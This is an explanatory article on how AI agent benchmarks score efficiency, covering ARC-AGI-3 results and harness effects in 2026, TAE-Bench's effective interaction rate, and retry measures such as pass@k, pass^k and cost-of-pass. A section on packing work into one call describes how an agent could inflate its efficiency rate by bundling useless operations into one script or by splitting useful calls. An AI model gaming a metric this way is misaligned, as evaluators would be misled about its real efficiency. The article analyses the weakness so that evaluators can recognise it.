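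SARBLOH's results show that the cap can do little to help an agent that leaves games unfinished. SARBLOH matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, and it earned the maximum score on nearly all of those. But it completed only 143 of the 183 public levels, and its overall score was 59.4%.

Under the revised cap, an agent can score 100% while playing somewhat worse than the human baseline on one level of every game, provided it does well enough on the others. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as proof that an AI matched or beat the baseline on every level of every game. That was true under the original cap, when any level below the baseline reduced the total.

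## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026: what raised the scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Models improved greatly, but in September ARC Prize also began testing them in a second harness that lets them remember more. The scores near 100% appear to come from that harness.

The games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games unpublished and uses them to test commercial models and produce the verified scores. The third set, also hidden, is for the prize competition on the data-science website Kaggle, where entries have to run on limited hardware without internet access. Scores from different sets aren't interchangeable. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

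### The verified scores

The best verified score at launch was 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. If every game had six levels, an agent could score about that much by matching people on the first level of one game in ten and completing nothing else. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

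Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For GPT-6 Astra, this means keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and summarizing the conversation when it grows too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports several of the newer scores below from the results that ARC Prize released on December 4:

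| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. The listed scores for the other three models match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

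In the standard harness, the best score rose from 30% in July to 63% in September and 81% in November. That is still fast progress, though slower than the jump from 30% in July to nearly 100% in September that appears in that list. The harness also changes the order of the models, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

The research group Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard (here "public" doesn't refer to the 25 public games). Because the score comes from that leaderboard, it doesn't show that Frieder's entry was better than the winner.

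### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 surprised OpenAI because the model had already beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the low score to the harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The conversation still included the model's past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters as text, so the conversation could hold no more than about 42 past screens. On a long level, this could remove the record of the experiments the model had used to work out the rules.

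OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens (units of text the model produces). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

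Because the model and the games stayed the same, the change in memory is the likely cause of the 25-point gain. But OpenAI changed both settings together in its published results, so they don't show how much each contributed. It also gave no action counts. The drop in output tokens shows that the model thought and wrote less, but the score doesn't count tokens. In one six-level game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. That raised the highest possible score for the game from 4.8% to 100%, so at least part of the gain came from completing more levels.

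The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the harder semi-private ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. If its score fell by the same proportion from the public to the semi-private games as it did in the official harness, it would be roughly 22% on the semi-private games, which is lower than Claude Opus 5's score.

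According to The Decoder, there was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had treated the two companies unequally by testing OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's already offered. Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed, while general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The two sets of scores that ARC Prize has published since September follow that principle.

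Specialized harnesses can raise scores much further. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, after reruns of the games on which it had done badly. The model has scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games in three different harnesses.

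Other teams got similar results with different designs. An agent built with the Strands Agents toolkit scored 99.95% on 25 games by keeping its history in an external log and retrieving only the relevant parts. It wrote 734 scripts in the process. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the model's verified score on the semi-private games, so the size of the gain is reliable only if the 100% was measured on the same games.

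Frieder's competition entry also relies on memory. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the conversation gets too long. But Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component. One of the two submissions selected for each ARC-AGI contest used weights that had received further training.

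### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

The most detailed results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra has six settings for how much it reasons before it answers. ARC Prize tested all six on the semi-private games in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
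| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort strongly affects scores in the standard harness but hardly affects them with the adapter. Astra scores 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. A model needs much less reasoning each turn if it retains its earlier work than if it has to reconstruct the game.

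At the "none" setting, the adapter still raises the score by more than 61 points. If the model produces no hidden reasoning at this setting, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the gain would have to come from how it handles the game's history, such as by summarizing it. A test with only one of the two features turned on would show whether this is right.

More reasoning effort generally made the runs cheaper. With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in the effort setting from none to max, probably because the model needed fewer actions when it thought more before each one. Every action requires another call to the model, which has to process the accumulated history again, so a few well-planned actions can cost less than many hasty ones. The cost figures support this explanation but don't prove it, because ARC Prize didn't publish the number of actions at each setting.

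Low effort in the standard harness does not fit the pattern, because it had the worst score and a fairly low cost. The cutoff at five times the human action count may explain the low cost, since a model that gets stuck on an early level reaches the cutoff sooner and its run ends there.

The semi-private set contains only some of the 110 unpublished games, so even the cheapest run, at $17,332, cost more than $150 per game. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

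ARC Prize also reports that runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast. It found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of a game and an effort setting that Astra had solved with both harnesses. Limiting the token comparison to shared successes avoids the selection effect that distorts efficiency figures on Online-Mind2Web.

### More levels or fewer actions

An agent can score higher by completing more levels or by taking fewer actions on each, and a better memory can help with both. The total score doesn't show how much each contributed. Astra's 63% in the standard harness could mean that it finished every level with 26% more actions than people, or that it matched people in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

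The two scores for Astra measure the total effect of the harness at each effort setting, but not how much of it came from completing more levels and how much from taking fewer actions. ARC Prize's replays show each action beside the model's reasoning, so a researcher can use them to count how many levels a model completed and how many actions each level took. To find how the harness changed those counts, the researcher would need replays of the same model playing the same games in both setups.

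The available evidence suggests that scores rose mainly because systems completed more levels. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. It now describes an almost binary pattern in which frontier models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people. SARBLOH, the program-writing system described earlier, fits this pattern because it lost most of its points on levels it never finished.

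At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline (the median among people who completed the level) on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures cover only the levels Astra completed, but with a score of 98.6%, it must have completed nearly all of them.

Astra saved actions by planning in notes, since only moves in the game count as actions. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the exact moves it planned, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded three changes to two colored mechanisms, in order. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

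ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to results from the other two harnesses, which used written notes.

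### Why the rise looked so sudden

Each level's score is the square of the agent's efficiency, so when efficiency improves steadily, scores stay low for a long time and then rise sharply. Efficiencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give scores of 4%, 25% and 81%. An agent with an efficiency below 0.2 scores zero because it reaches the cutoff before it completes the level.

The level weights have a similar effect. This is what an agent scores on a six-level game if it matches the human baseline on every level it completes:

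| Levels completed | Game score | Gain from the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 14.3% | 9.5 points |
| 3 | 28.6% | 14.3 points |
| 4 | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| 5 | 71.4% | 23.8 points |
| 6 | 100% | 28.6 points |

If each new model completed one more level than the last, each increase in score would be larger than the one before, because later levels have more weight. These weights probably explain more of the steep rise in 2026 than the squaring does. If a model either completes a level at roughly human pace or doesn't complete it at all, squaring has little effect on its score.

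The scoring rule makes early scores a poor guide to how far a model is from success. At 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol looked very weak at these games, but within weeks it scored 95% on the public set in a better harness. Still, the rule doesn't create progress where there is none, and the July experiment shows that better memory can help a model complete more levels.

### Differences above human level

A level's score is capped at 115% and a completed game's at 100%, so high scores don't show how much better than people a model is. An agent that exactly matches people on every level gets the same 100% as one that needs half as many actions. Without the 115% cap, a level completed with 51.7% fewer actions than people need would score about 429%.

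Astra at maximum effort scored 98.6% despite saving so many actions, so it must have played at least one level considerably more slowly than people or left one unfinished. If it had been only slightly slow on a single level, the surplus from other levels would have made up for it.

Small differences near the top mean little. Each semi-private game is worth at least 0.9 points, so Astra's scores of 98.4% at medium effort and 99.9% at high effort differ by less than two games, as do Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% and GPT-6.2's 100% in ARC Prize's results. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is accurate for the adapter. Scores on the standard harness can still improve, and models that score 100% can still be compared by number of actions and cost.

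The score also remains useful for comparing weaker models. ARC Prize's results list 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 35.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10.1% for Grok 4.7 and 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the strongest models, ARC Prize is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, according to Faisal. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas, a task with no obvious human step count to compare against.

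## TAE-Bench: judging each tool call by what it achieved

TAE-Bench, a tool-use benchmark from November 2026, looks at what each tool call achieved, whereas a step ratio treats every step beyond the reference as waste. *Beyond Task Success*, the paper that presents the benchmark, gives the example of an agent auditing an expense claim. The agent has to connect the amount in a spreadsheet, the total on a photographed receipt and a rule in a policy document. It can get the receipt total by looking at the photo, running text-recognition software or writing a script, so there is no single correct sequence of calls. An extra call can also make sense if the receipt is hard to read or looks like a duplicate.

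TAE-Bench includes a working solution for each task only to show that the task can be solved. An agent may use fewer calls and, unlike in MCPAgentBench, its calls don't have to match the recorded ones.

### Tasks and evidence graphs

In 148 of the 191 tasks, called routine tasks, the agent follows stated rules or standard procedures. In the other 43, called strategy tasks, it has to infer something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. A program checks the final answer, files or state and gives no partial credit. All models use the same harness and 27 tools.

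Three experts solved each task independently. The designers then pooled the experts' findings, traced each one to its source and arranged them in an evidence graph. The graph contains the facts, intermediate results and final states that a solution might need, with links showing which support which. In one receipt audit, for example, receipt C04 and the policy's rule on alcohol both support the conclusion that C04 is an alcohol expense.

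The graphs contain 11,846 items, or about 62 per task, and each item has an automatic check. The check for receipt C04 accepts either text from the receipt or a view of the original photo. A successful run doesn't have to cover the whole graph. For instance, an agent can skip the subtotals if it adds up all the expenses directly. The links document why each item matters, but the scoring rules don't use them, so the graph is scored as a checklist.

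### Four labels for calls

The scoring software gives every call except the final submission one of four labels:

- **Error:** the call failed.
- **Repeat:** an earlier successful call used the same tool with the same arguments.
- **Effective:** the call was the first to find an item in the graph, or it prepared the way for a call that did.
- **Redundant:** the call ran successfully but did neither.

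A preparatory call counts as effective only if it leads to evidence. If an agent writes a script, runs it and finds a new fact in the output, both calls are effective, but writing a script that the agent never runs is redundant. The software works out these connections from the logs, for example by tracking which version of a file a later call used.

These rules are harder on verification than the expense example suggests. An agent that reads a total and confirms it with a second tool gets no credit for the second call unless that call also finds something new. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again with the same request, the second read counts as a "repeat", even though checking edits is good practice. Viewing the photo satisfies the check for receipt C04, so an agent that can't read the photo and enlarges it could get credit for the first view but not for the enlarged one.

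### The effective interaction rate

The effective interaction rate (EIR) is the share of effective calls in each successful run, averaged over the n tasks the agent solved:

EIR = (1/n) × Σ Uᵢ / Tᵢ

Uᵢ is the number of effective calls on task i, and Tᵢ is the number of all calls except the submission.

On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the same correct answer. Sol made 3 calls and DeepSeek made 15. Each run had 2 effective calls, so their effective-call rates were 67% and 13%. Outcome-based scoring gives both runs 1. A step-discounted score with k = 1 and a reference of 3 calls would give Sol 1 and DeepSeek 0.20. Both efficiency measures put Sol ahead by a factor of five because the two runs had the same number of effective calls. In this case, the graph shows which calls were wasted but doesn't change the comparison.

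The measures can rank agents differently when the number of effective calls differs. An agent with 8 effective calls out of 10 has a rate of 80%, higher than Sol's 67%, even though it made more than three times as many calls. For this reason, *Beyond Task Success* recommends reading the rate together with the number of calls and other resources used.

### Results for 27 models

All 27 models had lower accuracy and a lower EIR on strategy tasks than on routine ones. These are the strategy results for seven of them, with calls and tokens averaged over all runs, including failures:

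| Model | Accuracy | EIR | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 2.46 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 | 1.30 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 12.58 million |
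| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 | 1.27 million |

Models with the same accuracy can have very different rates. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls and used five times as many tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest EIR of all 27 models but solved six fewer tasks than Astra. Each model ran each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks could be due to chance.

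Because the rate covers only solved tasks, it has the same selection problem as the ratio in Online-Mind2Web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 in the table, but Opus solved eight more tasks, probably including harder ones. On 91 tasks that Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 all solved, Opus had a rate of 76.5% and Sonnet 75.3%. Only eight of those were strategy tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which model is more efficient on hard problems.

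Comparing models from the same family on tasks that both solved shows what changes as models improve. In 22 such pairs, overall accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The more accurate model made fewer calls in 19 of these pairs and had a higher EIR in 19, but it made a larger share of its calls in batches in only six. Many pairs share a model, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent.

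On 102 shared tasks, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The labels also show that redundant calls accounted for 82% of the difference, and errors and repeats for only 8%. Both models made about 15 effective calls per task. A step count alone would have shown that Pro made fewer calls, but not that most of the calls it avoided were redundant.

Kimi-K3.1-Pro is an exception. It made fewer calls than its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on their shared tasks (27.0 vs. 29.7), but its EIR was 2.6 points lower. It improved more in how it grouped its calls. On 49 tasks with images, it made 18% fewer calls and used 47% fewer rounds.

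### Calls and generation rounds

A round is one response from the model, which can contain several tool calls. To find out whether rounds or calls better predict token use, the designers fitted a separate curve for each and tested the curves on tasks left out of the fit. Rounds were the better predictor for all 27 models. For the median model, rounds explained 93.5% of the variation in token use (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 79.0% for calls. In a typical fit, doubling the number of rounds roughly tripled the tokens.

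The reason is that the model processes the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose each tool result adds 1,000 tokens. If an agent makes ten calls one at a time, the model reads 1,000 tokens of results after the first call, 2,000 after the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. If it makes the same calls in two batches of five, it reads 5,000 and then 10,000, for a total of 15,000.

Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, but rereading still made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the 600 coding-agent runs studied in *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), the number of rounds explained 84% of the variation in cost (also on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. Kumar and Pandey caution that this doesn't show that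 agents could succeed with fewer rounds.

Counting calls and counting rounds can rank the same runs differently. Four models correctly audited the same 32 receipts. The last two columns apply the general formula with k = 1, using the lowest count among the four as the reference:

| Model | Calls | Rounds | Score by calls | Score by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
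| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Sol combined the receipts into four sheets, so it needed few calls. Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately, but made all 32 of those calls in two rounds. Across the routine tasks, Terra made more calls than GPT-6 Astra (18.6 compared with 14.7) but used about a third fewer tokens.

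Rounds are therefore the better unit for a step discount meant to reflect cost, much like the grouped actions in OSWorld-Human, but calls are more relevant if the concern is that any action might do damage. Batching has limits, because an agent often needs one result before it can choose the next call. In successful runs, the median model made 1.31 calls per round on routine tasks and 1.04 on strategy tasks.

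### What the graph can miss

*Beyond Task Success* acknowledges that a finite graph can leave out useful exploration. A similar problem arose in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests whether agents gather enough information before they act. Its handwritten requirements rejected four valid runs, one because the agent had got the same fact from a different tool. The researchers then fixed the requirements.

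A match doesn't prove that the agent understood what it found. In three failed TAE-Bench runs, agents gathered sound evidence but misapplied it, in one case by using a sample from a neighboring country. A match also doesn't prove that the call was necessary. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that even when a tool call supplied new and correct information, the model could often have solved the problem without tools.

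TAE-Bench describes a test of its labels in which two people would judge complete runs without seeing the software's verdicts. The software could miss up to 10% of useful calls and still pass, but the paper reports no results from this test. Small differences in EIR, such as the 2.6 points between the two Kimi models, are therefore hard to interpret. The 29-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 105 shared tasks is much less likely to come from labeling errors.

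### What the method requires

A step ratio requires only a step count and a reference, but EIR requires an evidence graph for every task and a detailed record of each run, including the text and images the model saw and the versions of the files it used. If part of this record is missing, the software may be unable to calculate EIR.

Task design, annotation and evaluation for TAE-Bench cost about $12,000, or $63 per task. This figure probably leaves out much of the researchers' own time, since it is very low for 573 complete human solutions and 5,157 model runs.

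*Beyond the Final Answer* describes TRACE, a method that needs no graph. After a successful run, a language model picks out the smallest set of the agent's findings that supports the answer, and the efficiency score is that set's share of all the findings. In a test with deliberately inserted useless steps, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94.6% of steps correctly, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B classified 70.5% correctly. Naturally occurring waste may be harder to recognize. TRACE also can't detect whether a shorter route existed, because it uses only what the agent found.

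### Putting more work into one call

An agent can raise its EIR by putting much of its work into one call, because a call counts as effective if it finds at least one new item. An agent that makes ten calls, four of them effective, has an EIR of 40%. If it ran the same ten operations in one script that prints the evidence, its EIR would be 100%, even though six of the operations would still be useless. On one TAE-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra set up a problem, solved it and saved the result in a single Python call. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did the same work in eight calls, with extra checks, and both were correct.

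Packing calls into a script raises the agent's rate only if the script includes the useless calls. If the agent merges its four effective calls and leaves the six useless ones separate, its rate falls to 1/7, or 14%. The agent can also raise its rate by splitting useful work. If it reads four relevant pages in one call and makes one useless call, its rate is 50%, but if it reads the pages in four calls, the rate is 80%. Packing also improves a step ratio, but splitting worsens it.

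Packing is often a real improvement. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots either through individual tool calls or by writing short programs. Writing programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. On the tasks it solved both ways, the model needed 49% fewer rounds and 65% fewer input tokens with programs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends a similar approach, in which one block of code can replace more than 20 separate calls.

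Stricter counting could address both ways of raising the rate. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighboring call, so splitting a call into several brings no benefit. By that standard, 68% of the calls in 221 runs by two Qwen models were removable. An evaluator has to inspect the code to see work packed into a single call. *Code4Scene* (2026), a benchmark for building 3D scenes, did this and found editing and retrieval operations that a count of named tools had missed. But its software could parse only 384 of the 832 Python requests from one of the four models, so this count was also incomplete.

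## Retries and failed attempts: what each way of counting does to the score

Suppose a task has a reference solution of 10 steps. An agent fails after 30 steps, starts again and fails after 20, then succeeds on its third attempt in 10. The general formula scores a single run, so an evaluator has to decide how to turn three attempts into one number. With k = 1, five common rules give these results:

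| Rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | Failure | 0 | Can the agent do the task the first time it sees it? |
| Mean over attempts | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 | 0.33 | How well does an average attempt go? |
| All steps summed | 10 / (30 + 20 + 10) | 0.17 | How much work did the success take? |
| Best attempt | 10 / 10 | 1 | Can the agent ever do it, given enough tries? |
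| All attempts must succeed | Two failures | 0 | Can a user rely on it every time? |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. A programmer who can test each answer and discard the bad ones might reasonably use the score for the best attempt. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs a measure closer to the one in the last row.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

The best-attempt rule is common in code generation, where it is called pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to test OpenAI's Codex models on 164 programming problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests.

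The obvious way to measure this is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. If c of n attempts succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

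Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the opposite measure for customer service agents, which have to get the same request right again and again. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the example above, with one success in three attempts, the formulas give:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
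| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1 and move apart as k grows, so neither means much unless the evaluator also reports k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sums up pass@k as "Can retries rescue the task?" and pass^k as "Is success consistently reproducible?"

On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was only about 25%. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

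Newer models show the same split. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of the models tested, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. A user who can check the results and retry might prefer Kimi-K3, while one who can't should probably choose Opus 5 or Astra.

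### Whether the attempts are independent

Both formulas treat the attempts as interchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this is valid when earlier attempts don't change the external state for later ones. The agent also has to start each attempt without notes or memories from previous attempts. Under these conditions, the first-attempt score and the mean over attempts estimate the same quantity, but the mean is less noisy.

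If the agent remembers its failures, the two scores measure different things. In the example, the third attempt may have taken only 10 steps because the agent had spent 50 steps learning what not to do. Summing the steps is then fairer, because scoring the best attempt would credit the agent with a 10-step solution that it needed 60 steps to find. If the attempts were independent, the first two contributed nothing to the third, and the agent got lucky on one try out of three.

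The decision to stop also affects the measured success rate. The agent in the example stopped because it had succeeded, and when an agent always stops at a success, the success rate in its logs is too high on average. If its true chance of success is 1 in 3 on each attempt and it always stops at its first success, its success rate per log averages 55%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance, as Chen and colleagues did.

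Many retries happen inside a single run. When an agent opens the wrong menu and goes back, for example, the extra steps count toward its total, and any changes it made to the environment during the failed part remain. A fresh attempt starts with a clean environment and usually a step count of zero. The same behavior can therefore lower an agent's score a lot or not at all, depending on whether the harness lets the run continue or restarts the task.

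ARC-AGI-3 combines features of both, since a reset restores the level but the agent keeps its memory and action count. On a level with a human baseline of 10 actions, the agent in the example would score 0, because it would reach the cutoff of 50 actions one move before the end of its second attempt. Without the cutoff, it would complete the level on its third attempt after 62 actions, including two resets, and score (10/62)², or 2.6%.

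### Expected steps per success

If an agent keeps trying until it succeeds and its attempts are independent, a simple formula gives the average total number of steps per success. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, s the average number of steps in a successful attempt, and f the average number in a failed one.

On average it makes 1/p attempts. One of them is the success, so the average number of failures is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p. Each failure takes f steps on average, which gives

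expected steps per success = s + ((1 − p) / p) × f

In the example, p is 1/3, s is 10 and f is 25, so the result is 10 + 2 × 25 = 60 steps, the same as the total in the log. Dividing the average length of all attempts by the success rate, 20 / (1/3), also gives 60. An evaluator can therefore calculate this figure from two numbers that many benchmarks already publish.

The formula shows when giving up early is a good strategy. Suppose one agent succeeds in half its attempts, with 20 steps per success and 100 per failure. It has one failure per success, so it needs 20 + 100 = 120 steps for each success. Another agent also takes 20 steps per success but succeeds in only 40% of its attempts, and it gives up after 20 steps when it is failing. It has 1.5 failures per success, so it needs 20 + 1.5 × 20 = 50 steps. If retries are allowed, the less successful agent completes the task in less than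 half as many steps. OSWorld-Human's failure multiplier also rewards short failures, but it doesn't depend on how many there are.

The calculation is much less reliable when it pools tasks of different difficulty. Suppose every attempt at either of two tasks takes 10 steps, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the calculation gives 20 steps per success. But solving the first task takes about 11 steps on average and the second takes 100, so the average across the two is about 56. If the agent can never solve the second task, the pooled figure is still finite, even though no number of retries would solve that task.

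### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same reasoning to money:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

Cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one correct answer, assuming independent attempts. If the model can't solve the problem, the cost is infinite. Cost-of-pass is often a better measure than steps for comparing models, because a step can cost far more with one model than with another.

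*Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) used it to compare agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and the use of tools. These are the results for four models in the same harness, with the expected number of attempts calculated from the success rate:

| Model | Success | Expected attempts per success | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | 1.6 | $3.54 |
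| GPT-4.1 | 53.3% | 1.9 | $0.98 |
| o1 | 52.1% | 1.9 | $3.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.6% | 5.7 | $0.13 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has the worst success rate but by far the lowest cost-of-pass, at $0.13. It solved none of the hardest questions, so its cost-of-pass on those is infinite. The $0.13 is the price of a correct answer only to the questions the model can solve, so someone who needs answers to all the questions can't get them at that price.

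Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. It gives two costs per attempt for what appears to be the same GPT-4.1 setup, $0.52 and $0.71, which lead to a cost-of-pass of $0.98 in one place and $1.32 in another. Small differences in its results are therefore not very reliable, although this hardly affects the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The OPPO team also tested retries that never reach the environment. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, GPT-4o rated them, and the agent carried out the highest-rated one. Going from one proposal to four raised the success rate from 53.3% to 53.9%, token use by a third, and cost-of-pass from $0.98 to $1.28. A benchmark that counts only actions in the environment, as ARC-AGI-3 does, would not count the rejected proposals.

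The team used these and other tests to build its own agent, which kept 96.7% of the performance of OWL, an existing open-source agent, and cut the cost from $0.398 to $0.228. The study reports a 28.4% improvement in cost-of-pass, but the improvement should be about 41% if both costs are per attempt.

An average cost can also hide how expensive the last few successes are. The study varied the maximum number of steps:

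| Maximum steps | Success | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.8% | 88,000 | 210,000 |
| 8 | 52.7% | 171,000 | 324,000 |
| 12 | 53.3% | 243,000 | 456,000 |

The last column is the number of tokens divided by the success rate. Going from 8 steps to 12 used 72,000 more tokens per attempt and raised the success rate by 0.6 percentage points, or 12 million tokens for each additional success. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, but even a gain several times larger would have taken millions of tokens per additional success.

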